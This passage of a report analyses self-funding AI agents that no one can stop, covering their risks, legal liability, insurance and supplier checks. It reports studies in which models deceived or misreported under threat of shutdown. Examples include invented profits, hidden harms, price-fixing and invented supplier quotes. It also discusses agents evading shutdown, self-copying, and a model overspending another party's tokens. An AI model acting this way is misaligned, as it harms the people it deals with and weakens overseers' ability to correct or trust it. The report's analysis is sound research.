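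Supporters can also reply that whoever can correct an agent can corrupt it, but sharing the power to correct it among several parties reduces that danger without making every mistake permanent. The argument for keeping agents correctable is much stronger for a language model that deals with strangers and has to interpret what they want than for a very simple program, such as a smart contract that pays a fixed sum every Friday, which has few ways to go wrong.

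### The pressure to earn

A firm can keep a loss-making agent going through a bad month or close it down. A self-funding agent has to find the money itself, which might push it towards dishonest work:

1. An agent that must earn to keep running will favour whatever brings in money.
2. Some fraud and other illegal work pays better than honest work.
3. An agent that learns from its results may discover this.
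4. Therefore, an agent launched for an honest purpose may drift into crime.

Qu and colleagues point out that people already use language models for spam and for phishing, messages that trick people into revealing passwords. They also imagine an agent that hires people to distribute drugs, and compare it with *Daemon*, a 2006 novel in which a dead programmer's software recruits killers. The spam and phishing are evidence that models can do such work when criminals ask them to, but not that an agent built to sell translations would start doing it.

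Some experimental evidence suggests that the threat of closure changes behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models played investors who chose internet memes to post in a simulated market. Some of the memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. All ten models chose harmful memes more often when they had to hit a financial target to stay in the market, by an average of 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39 to 61 per cent. The rule that eliminated unsuccessful investors, which resembles the conditions a self-funding agent operates under, had more effect than the size of the reward or the threatening language.

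However, the models chose harmful memes at the higher rate from the first round, with no clear trend afterwards, so a short test before launch could reveal the behaviour. The models also became less open about it. Without the threat, GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme, but with the threat it did so only 43 per cent of the time. An operator who relied on the model's written reasoning would therefore get fewer warnings when harmful choices were more common.

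*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested conduct closer to fraud than posting a cruel meme. In its simulation, models were warned that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal, then reported a company's results to its board. They reported accurately for 2020, but every model sometimes invented a profit for the loss-making years from 2022 to 2024. The comparison between years doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, since a manager with good results has no losses to hide.

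The simulation most like a self-funding business is Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run competing vending machines for a year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, and the simulation shuts down any agent that fails to pay for ten days in a row. Li, Acquisti and colleagues examined 2,583 emails between the agents in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). They classed 12.6 per cent as containing false claims, manipulation, price-fixing or threats, although nobody had told the agents to behave that way.

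The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. Li and colleagues found no clear link with falling revenue, a more direct measure of income pressure, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large reduction in the odds or more than a doubling. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of competing coffee businesses, found no misconduct when agents tried to maximise income without a target or a threat of replacement.

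There is decent evidence that a threat of elimination can make models behave worse, but little evidence that losing money gradually turns honest agents into criminals. All of this evidence comes from simulations, where nobody lost real money and no police could investigate.

Dishonest agents could become more common even if no agent changed its behaviour. In an illustrative case, 100 agents are honest and 10 cheat. Each month, 10 per cent of the honest agents run out of money, but only 5 per cent of the cheats do. The cheats' share would rise from 9 to 16 per cent in a year and to 27 per cent in two. Operators could interrupt this by shutting down profitable cheats, but nobody could do that if the agents were beyond anyone's control.

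The best reply to this is that cheating may not be profitable. In tournaments between the meme investors, the more ethical agents finished ahead overall. Six of the ten models also earned a lower return under the threat of elimination, even though they chose more harmful memes. Market rules can also make cheating less attractive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that when a simulated online market relied on sellers' reputations alone, the level of deception was similar whatever the cause of sellers' financial stress. Adding a form of warranty almost eliminated deception by sellers who faced high fees or financial distress. It helped much less during a price war, which a successful self-funding agent is likely to face once others copy it.

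### Resources and survival

An agent might also seek money for reasons that have nothing to do with how it was funded. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. The argument runs:

1. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal.
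2. A capable agent chooses means that serve its goal.
3. Therefore, capable agents will tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, even if nobody wanted them to.
4. If nobody can stop such an agent or take its resources back, it may go much further than its makers intended.

An agent may have reason to avoid shutdown simply because continuing leaves more outcomes open. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while continuing lets the agent choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in random order, there is a nine in ten chance that the best one requires it to keep running.

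Allen and colleagues apply the idea to "unstoppable autonomous agents", which they define as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. This is stricter than Hu and Rong's definition of sovereignty, which requires only that no single party can stop the agent. Someone could launch an unstoppable agent on purpose, or an ordinary agent could escape from its sandbox and copy itself. In August 2026, the survey still described copying onto outside infrastructure as out of reach, partly because models struggled with identity checks. In October, models got further in simplified tests by Anthropic.

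Training often captures people's intentions imperfectly, so even an agent with a harmless purpose may do damage. The survey treats instrumental convergence as making this problem worse, because an agent that also gathers resources could do more damage. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists hypothetical purchases by an agent with money: machines to hold copies of itself, computing to train other models, disinformation services and weapons from illegal online markets.

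The theory alone is not a reliable basis for predicting an agent's behaviour. The count above assumes that every ranking is equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random. They can train a model to accept being switched off, which would put that outcome much higher in its ranking. The theory also describes the best strategy for reaching a goal, but a language model may instead do what its training has made habitual.

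Even an agent that is good at strategy has reason to stop acquiring resources when they cost more than they are worth. The translation agent might benefit from a second server as a backup, but paying for a thousand would bankrupt it. An agent that seeks money also won't necessarily steal it, since most businesses want more money and earn it legally.

The OpenAI research model that spent somebody else's test tokens gives the theory limited support, because its goal was unrelated to wealth. But it then completed its task, so spending the tokens looks more like an improper shortcut than a general tendency to accumulate resources.

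For self-funding agents, these objections matter less than they first appear to. The developer may have given such an agent the goal of staying in operation, so no theory is needed to infer that it will try. Qu and colleagues name long-term survival and sustained revenue as typical objectives. It is uncertain how far the agent would go to achieve them.

### Effects on markets, work and politics

A single agent with a small wallet can do only so much damage. The broader objection concerns many such agents, or a few very rich ones:

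1. Agents that answer to no one may become numerous or wealthy.
2. Societies limit the abuse of economic and political power by punishing, taxing or removing those who hold it.
3. These methods work poorly on an agent that has no owner and that nobody can stop.
4. Therefore, such agents could do harm on a scale that existing institutions can't contain.

Most of the evidence so far is about AI agents in general:

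| Effect | Demonstrated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Market instability | A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other models | Many agents make the same mistake at once and disrupt a market |
| Collusion | Agents propose and form price cartels in simulations | Agents sustain cartels in real markets |
| Loss of work | Agents complete some freelance projects, and websites let agents hire people | Self-funding agents push down wages and become large employers |
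| Loss of political power | Nothing specific to agents without a controller | Wealthy agents buy influence, or people lose the ability to direct their own societies |

The concern about instability is that AI models are alike and so may fail together. Suppose that 100 trading agents each have a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake on any day. If their mistakes are independent, about one agent goes wrong each day, with little effect on the market. If they all run on the same model and always fail together, all 100 go wrong at once on about one day in a hundred. Allen and colleagues suggest designing markets for agents with deliberately varied objectives. They acknowledge that people also cause correlated failures and that financial systems already have safeguards against such failures.

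Variety may also make collusion harder. Li and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that price collusion between AI agents weakens when the agents differ, as they usually do in practice. In Vending-Bench Arena, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to start such collusion by emailing a competitor to suggest common prices, including $3.00 for water, to keep margins "healthy for everyone". But among the emails that Li and colleagues flagged, false claims were much more common than collusion.

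Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to compete hardest with freelance programmers in junior and mid-level jobs, because software can check much of that work automatically. This seems plausible, but a firm that controls its agents would compete with the same freelancers at nearly the same price. Whether anyone controls the agents matters more for who receives the profits. A firm's owners spend their profits or pay tax on them, whereas an agent with its own wallet could keep accumulating money that no person can use.

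Agents could also become employers. A website called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks, and Qu and colleagues fear that agents will use human labour to keep themselves running. People could earn money from these jobs, but they would have no manager to appeal to over an unsafe task or missing wages, which is a disadvantage even if few agents ever hire anyone.

The most far-reaching objection is a political forecast. In January 2025, according to CryptoRank, Buterin warned that creating self-replicating AI without equally strong tools for people risked "permanent human disempowerment". The forecast is weak in assuming that agents no one controls will become numerous or wealthy. By Hodge's estimate, the total that agents spend through x402, including agents with operators, wouldn't buy much political influence. This gives reason to doubt that the danger is close,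 but doesn't rule it out later.

### Will such agents stay rare?

There may never be many agents that nobody can stop if they are expensive to build and unattractive to developers. Qu and colleagues reply that rare technologies can still matter, because early computer viruses, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains were all marginal at first but had lasting effects. The examples support this point, but they leave out the many rare technologies that stayed harmless and were forgotten.

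How long an agent runs is a better reason for concern. One agent that causes $100 of harm a day for 1,000 days does as much damage as 100 similar agents whose operators each stop them after ten days. An agent that can copy itself also may not stay rare. But an agent that nobody can stop is unlikely to hurt anyone if it holds $50 and has no customers. Rarity is therefore a fair reply to forecasts about wages and political power, which depend on large numbers or great wealth, but a poor reply to the argument from correction, which applies to a single agent.

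### Will better alignment be enough?

Alignment means training a model to act as people intend, even when it could gain by doing otherwise. A perfectly aligned agent would refuse to cheat even to survive, so people would have much less need to stop it. Qu and colleagues expect alignment to reduce the risk but not remove it.

Tests by Andon Labs suggest that improvements in agents' behavior can be lost from one model to the next. In the company's vending simulations, earlier Claude models had deceived others and sought power over them while trying to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels and that the company found no such deception, but the model also earned less. The next report, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, describes a return to the old tactics. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and it formed price-fixing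 cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations.

Opus 5 was no better. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law and later moved towards fixing them anyway. It also invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents. Breaking a price-fixing truce may help customers by lowering prices, but the invented quotes are harder to excuse.

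*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation. They might behave better in a real shop, but that is only partly reassuring. The research model that spent somebody else's tokens excused itself by saying they had no cash value, so a model may also treat a real person's account as though it didn't matter.

An operator who disliked Fable 5's behaviour could have kept using Opus 4.8 and accepted lower earnings. Nobody can make that choice for a sealed agent. If it runs its own copy of a model, it keeps that model's faults, and if it buys access from a provider, its behaviour may get worse whenever the provider replaces the model. Better alignment would reduce the danger from an agent that nobody can stop, but its deployer would have to get the alignment right before launch, because nobody could correct it afterwards.

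### Do agents under human control cause the same harm?

Supporters can point out that agents with operators also lie, steal and break into computers. A variation on the meme experiment supports their argument. Sakib and colleagues had three of the models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, so the models' own survival was no longer at stake. On average, the models recommended harmful memes 9 percentage points more often than they had chosen them for themselves.

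The 2026 incidents at OpenAI also partly support this reply. The company could stop the agents involved, so the incidents can't show that agents behave worse when nobody controls them.

The power to stop an agent can limit the harm it does after someone has noticed that harm. OpenAI eventually shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If nobody had been able to, the agents could have continued for as long as they had computing power. The extra harm from an agent that no one can stop is the harm it does between when someone would have stopped it and when it stops anyway.

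Sometimes control makes no difference, for instance when an agent has spent everything in its wallet before its operator notices a problem. It matters most when the operator acts quickly and the agent could otherwise do harm for a long time.

Operator control helps least when the operator is the criminal. Someone who runs an agent to defraud people won't switch it off, so their victims depend on a host, a payment company or a court being able to do so. An agent that nobody could stop would suit such a person, because it could keep defrauding people after the police had arrested its owner.

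## Who answers for the harm an agent does?

Someone who loses money through an agent's mistake needs a person or company to claim it from. Usually there is one, because most operators are businesses with a name and a bank account. The claim is much harder to pursue when the operator is anonymous or has given up control of the agent.

Suppose the translation agent turns "15 days" into "50 days" in a supply contract. The customer, a small exporter, relies on the translation, delivers late and has to pay a $50,000 penalty. The agent's wallet holds $2,000. How much the exporter gets back depends on who is legally responsible and what they can pay.

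### When a firm runs the agent

In the cloud version, the exporter has a contract with the translation firm, even if no employee ever saw the order. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that lets programs form a contract without any person reviewing what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also allows such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In the EU, each country's contract law determines whom an automated order binds.

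When an agent shops for a user, the same approach usually makes the user the buyer. The law is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. If the firm had told its agent to refuse legal documents and the agent accepted the contract anyway, a court would probably still hold the firm to the order, because the exporter couldn't have known about the instruction. But the statutes were written when programs were much simpler, and courts have had little chance to apply them to agents that negotiate.

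In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, considered a case in which the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this chatbot couldn't spend money, but the reasoning fits the translation firm well.

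The exporter could therefore sue the firm, though the firm's terms of service might cap what it owes at the price of the service, as software companies' terms often do. If a court upheld such a cap, the exporter would get back the price of one translation. The firm could in turn try to recover its loss from the model provider, whose terms probably contain a similar limit.

A victim without a contract can try suing for negligence or product liability. In the US, these are mostly matters of state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable.

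The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. A victim must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not negligence. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely.

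The directive still wouldn't help the exporter. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are probably the most common kind of harm from agents that handle money. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so the exporter would have to rely on national contract and negligence law.

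The EU's AI Act regulates companies but gives victims no right to compensation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now start on December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

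A translation agent for exporters is probably not high-risk. The delay matters more to someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. Victims can often use the breach of a safety duty as evidence of negligence, but in December 2026 they can't yet do that with these duties.

### Finding out who stands behind an agent

These claims are of little use if the exporter doesn't know whom to sue. An agent may show its customers only a blockchain address. Its signatures prove that the same private key signed last month's payment and today's, but they don't reveal who holds the key.

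A firm can link itself to its agent with a signed delegation, a statement that the agent with a certain key may do certain tasks for the firm, up to a set amount and until a set date. Google's payment mandates do this for purchases. Anyone who deals with the agent can check the signature, which proves that the holder of the firm's key approved the arrangement. They also need a bank or another trusted party to confirm that the key belongs to the firm. Otherwise the agent could present a validly signed delegation in the name of a company that doesn't exist.

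*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on the identity checks banks make on their customers. The checker asks who operates the agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, what it can do and what it is permitted to do. The checker also asks what evidence ties each action to an instruction, and who can pause the agent or put things right. Ability and permission are separate questions because an agent that can sign a $5,000 order may be authorised to spend only $50.

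These checks would give the exporter a name and a way to complain. But somebody has to repeat them whenever the agent changes its model, tools or owner, and few customers would pay for that when ordering a $10 translation. The evidence also has no common format yet.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries on a blockchain for agents that have no bank or platform to vouch for them. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. The reputation registry collects feedback from customers. Through the validation registry, an agent can request a check on a piece of its work, and the validator records a result from 0 to 100.

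The identity registry doesn't require a responsible person. In a later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, the standard file has no field for the operator's legal name. The owner can also sell the agent's token, so a customer who looked up an agent in May could be dealing with a different owner in June. The blockchain would show the transfer from one address to another, but not who controlled either address.

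The registries contain many entries but few working agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 of the 32,343 entries. Only 3 per cent of entries on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file and at least one live service.

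The feedback is no more reliable. An agent's owner can't rate it from the address that owns it, but can use another address. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base as part of coordinated groups of fake identities. On Base, removing the flagged reviewers' feedback would leave 86.8 per cent of rated agents with no valid feedback.

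Some flagged reviewers may be genuine, but the scores would be poor evidence even without the fakes. Reviewers can use different scales, and few prove they ever dealt with the agent. Manipulating a reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The validation registry might provide better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks.

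| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain address | The same key signed each message | Who holds the key |
| Signed delegation | The holder of another key approved the agent for certain tasks | Whose key that is, unless someone has checked |
| "Know Your Agent" check | What the checker verified on a given date | What has changed since |
| Identity registry | An address owns the agent's entry | Who owns the address |
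| Reputation registry | Certain addresses left feedback | Whether they were real customers |
| Validation registry | A validator gave a result for a piece of work | Whether the validator was right |

Even an honestly earned reputation doesn't compensate a buyer for a loss. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer risks. The translation agent could have a thousand satisfied customers and still have only $2,000 to pay the exporter.

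### Why nobody may accept responsibility for a sovereign agent

If the exporter had used the enclave version and the agent's deployer was anonymous, the exporter might turn to the companies whose systems kept the agent running. Hu and Rong argue that each of these companies has a reason to disclaim responsibility.

Cable companies, internet providers, hosts and TEE manufacturers can say they couldn't see what the agent was doing. Validators can say they process every valid transaction and may lose money if they refuse one. That leaves the agent, which isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it.

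Hu and Rong compare this with what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome but none meets the usual conditions for blame. In a large company, an investigator can at least follow the chain of command, but the parties beneath a sovereign agent may be connected only by the software they use.

The argument is convincing for cable companies but less so for hosts. The owner of a machine may not know what it is running, but a court or a victim can tell them. If they keep renting it to the agent after that, they can no longer plead ignorance. Similarly, under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies that host content can lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal activity and don't act quickly. Such a rule might help later victims, but it wouldn't compensate the exporter for a loss that happened before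 anyone warned the host.

Hu and Rong also cite four ways in which the law can fail to govern these agents, from earlier work they did with Janna Tay:

- **Jurisdiction:** the agent runs on a worldwide network, so no single country's law fully applies.
- **Technical reach:** its design resists outside control.
- **Enforcement:** even if the authorities identify and punish the deployer, they may be unable to stop the agent.
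- **Accountability:** the agent has no legal personality, so it can't bear legal duties.

Jurisdiction is a real but overstated problem. Courts regularly hear claims about harm suffered in their own country, so the exporter could probably sue at home. Collecting damages from a deployer abroad would be harder.

Technical reach and enforcement matter most to someone who wants to stop the agent. The exporter wants compensation, which a deployer with enough money could pay while the agent kept running. As for accountability, a car has no legal personality either, yet its victims can sue the driver or the manufacturer. The four failures show that a court may be unable to do anything to the agent itself, but not that its deployer is immune from legal action. Hu and Rong's list of layers omits the deployer.

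### Can a deployer escape liability by giving up control?

A deployer can reasonably be blamed for harm done by an agent they can no longer stop or correct, because they chose to release it. They might argue that this is unfair, but someone who lets a heavy cart roll down a hill is responsible for letting go, even if they can't stop it halfway.

No court appears to have decided who answers for harm done by an AI agent, but courts have dealt with blockchain services whose founders gave up control. One such service, run by a company called bZeroX, let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 bZeroX handed its software to an organisation, later called the Ooki DAO, whose token holders ran it by voting. According to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a founder had told users that the transfer would make the business "enforcement-proof".

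In 2022 bZeroX and its two founders agreed to pay $250,000 to settle charges brought by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered the company's successor, the Ooki DAO, to pay $643,542 and take down its website. The DAO never appeared in court, so the judge didn't hear the best arguments for its side.

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, is closer to a sovereign agent because its developers gave up the power to change its main smart contracts. In 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't sanction those contracts as property because nobody could own or control them. Earlier that year, a Dutch court had sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. The Dutch court held the developers responsible because the service worked as they had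 designed it.

The two rulings come from different countries and concern different laws, but they suggest that a government can act against the people who wrote a piece of code even when it cannot act against the code itself. They are a weaker guide to the exporter's case, because Tornado Cash was built to conceal the origin of money, whereas the translation agent has a harmless purpose and made a mistake. To win a negligence claim, the exporter would have to show that the deployer was careless, for example by releasing an agent for legal documents with no way to correct its errors.

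Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. A deployer might say, for instance, that the model provider had replaced the model two years after the launch.

The revised EU directive may unintentionally encourage developers to give up control. A manufacturer that can still update a product may be liable for defects that appear later, including those caused by a missing safety update. It has a better chance of avoiding this liability if it can't update the product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any business, and this exemption may apply to some experimental agents.

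Courts could reduce this incentive by treating the lack of any way to correct a long-running agent as a defect in itself. That seems a fair reading of the directive, because people may reasonably expect an agent that deals with strangers for years to have some means of repair.

So a deployer probably can't escape liability just by giving up control, though in practice they may escape it because nobody can identify them or because they have no money. Qu and colleagues add that legal risk may not deter people who act from ideology, curiosity or malice, especially if an agent is cheap to launch. Liability would still discourage ordinary businesses, which have more to lose.

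### Liability for those who profit

If the deployer can't pay, others who gained from the agent could be held liable. Qu and colleagues propose that people who materially help to deploy an agent, or benefit from it, should keep some liability, especially if they left out legally required safeguards.

"Benefit" could cover many people, however. A developer who takes 40 per cent of the surplus from an agent's copies is closely connected to the business and has a good chance of noticing problems. A host that earns $90 a month in rent is much less connected and much less likely to notice them. If the host risked a $50,000 claim for each machine, it would probably stop renting to anyone whose work it couldn't inspect, including hospitals that use TEEs to protect patients' records.

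A fairer rule would hold whoever launches or directs the agent fully liable. Passive investors would owe no more than the profits they received, and hosts and other suppliers would be liable only if they kept serving the agent after a warning. This wouldn't always cover the victim's loss, but it would discourage people from collecting an agent's profits while denying responsibility for its mistakes.

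### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance would pay the victim even if the deployer had disappeared. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes an untested scheme with different rules for different levels of risk. High-risk agents, such as those in healthcare, would need insurance, registration as a legal entity and frequent audits. Moderate-risk agents would need insurance and occasional audits, while insurance for minimal-risk agents would be optional. Premiums would be lower for safer agents, and users could also insure themselves against their own agents' mistakes.

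Whether an agent could afford insurance depends on how often agents cause losses. Suppose one in a thousand causes a $50,000 loss each year. The average loss is then $50 per agent, and an insurer might charge $75 to cover its own expenses. The translation agent could afford that from its surplus of $2 a day, or $730 a year. If one agent in fifty caused such a loss, the average would be $1,000 a year, and the premium would put the agent out of business. That would be a good result, because the agent would be doing more harm than its profits could cover.

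Insurance for agents is hard to price when there are few records of past losses. Copies of one agent may also make the same mistake at the same time, which could bankrupt a small insurer. Insurers would probably charge much more to cover an agent that nobody could correct, or refuse to cover it.

A bond is money set aside in advance to pay claims. A smart contract could hold the money and release it when an agreed arbitrator signed an award, so the victim wouldn't need to find the deployer. But a bond ties up far more money than an insurance premium. The translation agent would need more than 68 years to save $50,000 from its surplus. It could afford a smaller bond, but that would cover only small losses.

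Insurance and bonds depend on somebody refusing to deal with agents that have neither. A government can require a registered company to have insurance, but it can't easily require this of an anonymous agent, so hosts, marketplaces or customers would have to ask for proof.

### Should an agent be a legal person?

A court could order the agent itself to pay if the law recognised it as a legal person. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version of this idea, in which people could sue or fine an agent and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Their reasons are practical. The agent may have money, and it may be the only party still around when the harm comes to light. These reasons don't depend on whether an agent deserves rights.

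A judgment against a sealed agent does little good, however, if no court can reach its money. Qu and colleagues therefore want enforceable duties attached to the agent's assets, so that a court could have those assets frozen or seized. The means to do so would have to be arranged before launch or depend on a third party, such as the stablecoin's issuer. Freezing the tokens would punish the agent but wouldn't pay the exporter unless the issuer also created replacements.

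The main objection to legal personality is that it could shield the deployer. Someone could launch a risky agent, take the profits and leave the agent liable for damage it has almost no money to cover. Chaffer and colleagues accept that giving agents legal status would move the burden away from developers and operators, and they call the implications worrying. They still want developers and operators to be accountable first.

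A shield would also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose extra checks cost $300 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50,000 loss from 2 to 1 per cent. They would save customers $500 a year on average, so they are worth buying. But if the agent can lose only its $2,000, the checks save it just $20 a year. A profit-seeking agent would skip them, and so would a deployer who wasn't liable for the rest. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

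### Companies without members

It may be possible to give an agent something close to legal personality without any new law. The law professor Shawn Bayern made this argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a common type of US business whose owners, called members, can largely write its internal rules themselves:

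1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. They adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a certain program decides.
3. They transfer the program's money and other property to the company.
4. They resign, and under the agreement the company continues without any members.

The company could then own property, make contracts and go to court, with a program making its decisions. The law would still recognise only the company as a person, but in practice the program would have many of the same powers.

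The last step is the most doubtful. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, say that legislators never intended to allow companies without members and that courts are unlikely to accept them. Bayern has also suggested having two companies own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these arrangements works.

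Even if it does, it wouldn't fully protect the company's founder. Limited liability protects members from the company's debts, but not from claims about their own wrongdoing. The exporter could argue that the founder was negligent in releasing the agent. A court can also disregard a company that someone has used to cheat its creditors, and leaving the company with far too little money to cover its risks would count against the founder. But the exporter would have to find the founder first, and these claims are slow and uncertain.

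### What the exporter recovers

The table covers the case where the exporter proves its claim, no contract limits the amount, and legal costs are zero. Each row shows one remedy on its own unless otherwise noted.

| Remedy | Exporter recovers | Exporter still loses |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy against a sealed agent with an anonymous deployer | $0 | $50,000 |
| Liability of an operator with enough money | $50,000 | $0 |
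| Liability of a known deployer who has $15,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| Liability limited to $6,000 that investors received in profits | $6,000 | $44,000 |
| Insurance that covers up to $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| A $10,000 bond | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Legal personality, if a court can seize the wallet | $2,000 | $48,000 |
| Legal personality with $25,000 of insurance | $27,000 | $23,000 |

Legal personality adds very little here, because the exporter can't collect money the agent doesn't have. It would help the exporter more if the agent were as rich as the original Spore.fun agent, which could have paid the whole claim. But it could leave the exporter worse off than under today's law if it replaced the liability of a solvent operator.

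An operator with enough money can pay for the harm as fully as a good insurance policy would, so the ordinary case needs no special remedy. Insurance matters most when the deployer is poor or unknown, but it has to be in place before the mistake. A customer with $50,000 at stake should ask for proof of insurance before ordering, and use a human translator if the agent has none.

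## What can still check an agent that no single party can stop?

Insurance and bonds pay for harm that an agent has already done, but someone still has to limit what it does next. If no single party can stop the agent, two kinds of check remain. The companies it depends on can withdraw their services, and its developer can build in limits before release. Companies already refuse service and freeze money. Built-in limits are common in ordinary wallets and blockchain services, but rare in agents meant to run themselves.

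### What each supplier can refuse

| Party | What it can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Close the agent's account | Stop the program or take its money |
| Host | Switch off its machine and refuse to rent out another | Stop copies on other hosts' machines |
| TEE manufacturer | Stop vouching for a type of processor | Switch off an enclave that is already running |
| Exchange | Refuse to change the agent's tokens into ordinary money | Touch tokens that the agent holds itself |
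| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze its own tokens at the agent's address | Freeze other tokens or stop the program |

The processor's manufacturer has the least direct check. If it stopped vouching for a type of processor, perhaps after finding a flaw, an agent on that type would keep running but could no longer prove which program it was. This would also affect every hospital or bank that used the same type, so it is a poor way to deal with one bad agent.

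### Stablecoin freezes

An issuer can freeze tokens because their smart contract lets the issuer block an address. Whoever controls the address still has the private key but can't transfer the tokens or redeem them for dollars. *StableAML* (2026), a study of money laundering, cites evidence that freezes have locked up more than $4 billion of USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin, and more than $1 billion of USDC. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists a $182 million Tether freeze connected with Venezuela's state oil company.

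AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* describes a delay between the start of a Tether freeze and its enforcement on the blockchain. The delay was 44 minutes in one case, and more than $78 million left wallets during such delays. These figures exclude the time it takes for someone to notice a problem and persuade Tether to act, which is probably much longer. A spending ceiling would limit how much an agent could move in the meantime.

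The issuer also decides whether to act. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* reports that wallets belonging to Huione, a group the US Treasury targeted for laundering billions of dollars, kept moving huge sums of USDT while authorities tried to cut the group off from the financial system. Small agents may attract even less attention. The law firm EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* reports that Tether blocked 4,858 addresses in twelve months and froze over $2.24 billion, or about $461,000 per address. A few very large freezes probably raise that average, but the translation agent's $2,000 would still be an unusually small target.

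A mistaken freeze is hard to reverse. EMM Legal says that only 3.6 per cent of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked, and that Tether permanently destroyed more than half of all frozen USDT in 2025. The rate of unblocking may be low because most freezes were justified, but an honest agent without an operator would have nobody to contest a freeze on its behalf.

An issuer can freeze only its own tokens. Ether, Ethereum's own coin, has no issuer, but some networks can freeze their own coins too. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks that found 16 with working functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with fairly minor changes.

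### Why several refusals can stop what one can't

An agent needs a machine, a model and money, but it may have several possible suppliers of each. The suppliers of any one of these can stop it if they all refuse to serve it. Suppose the translation agent could use four model providers, three hosts and two stablecoins. None of those nine companies could stop it alone, but the three hosts could together. So could the two stablecoin issuers, once the services the agent had already paid for ran out.

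Different kinds of refusal also reinforce each other. Suppose two copies of the agent run on machines rented from different hosts. If one host switches its machine off, the other copy can pay for a replacement. If the issuer freezes the agent's money instead, both copies keep running until their rent is due. If both happen on the same day, the remaining copy can't pay for a replacement or for its own next bill.

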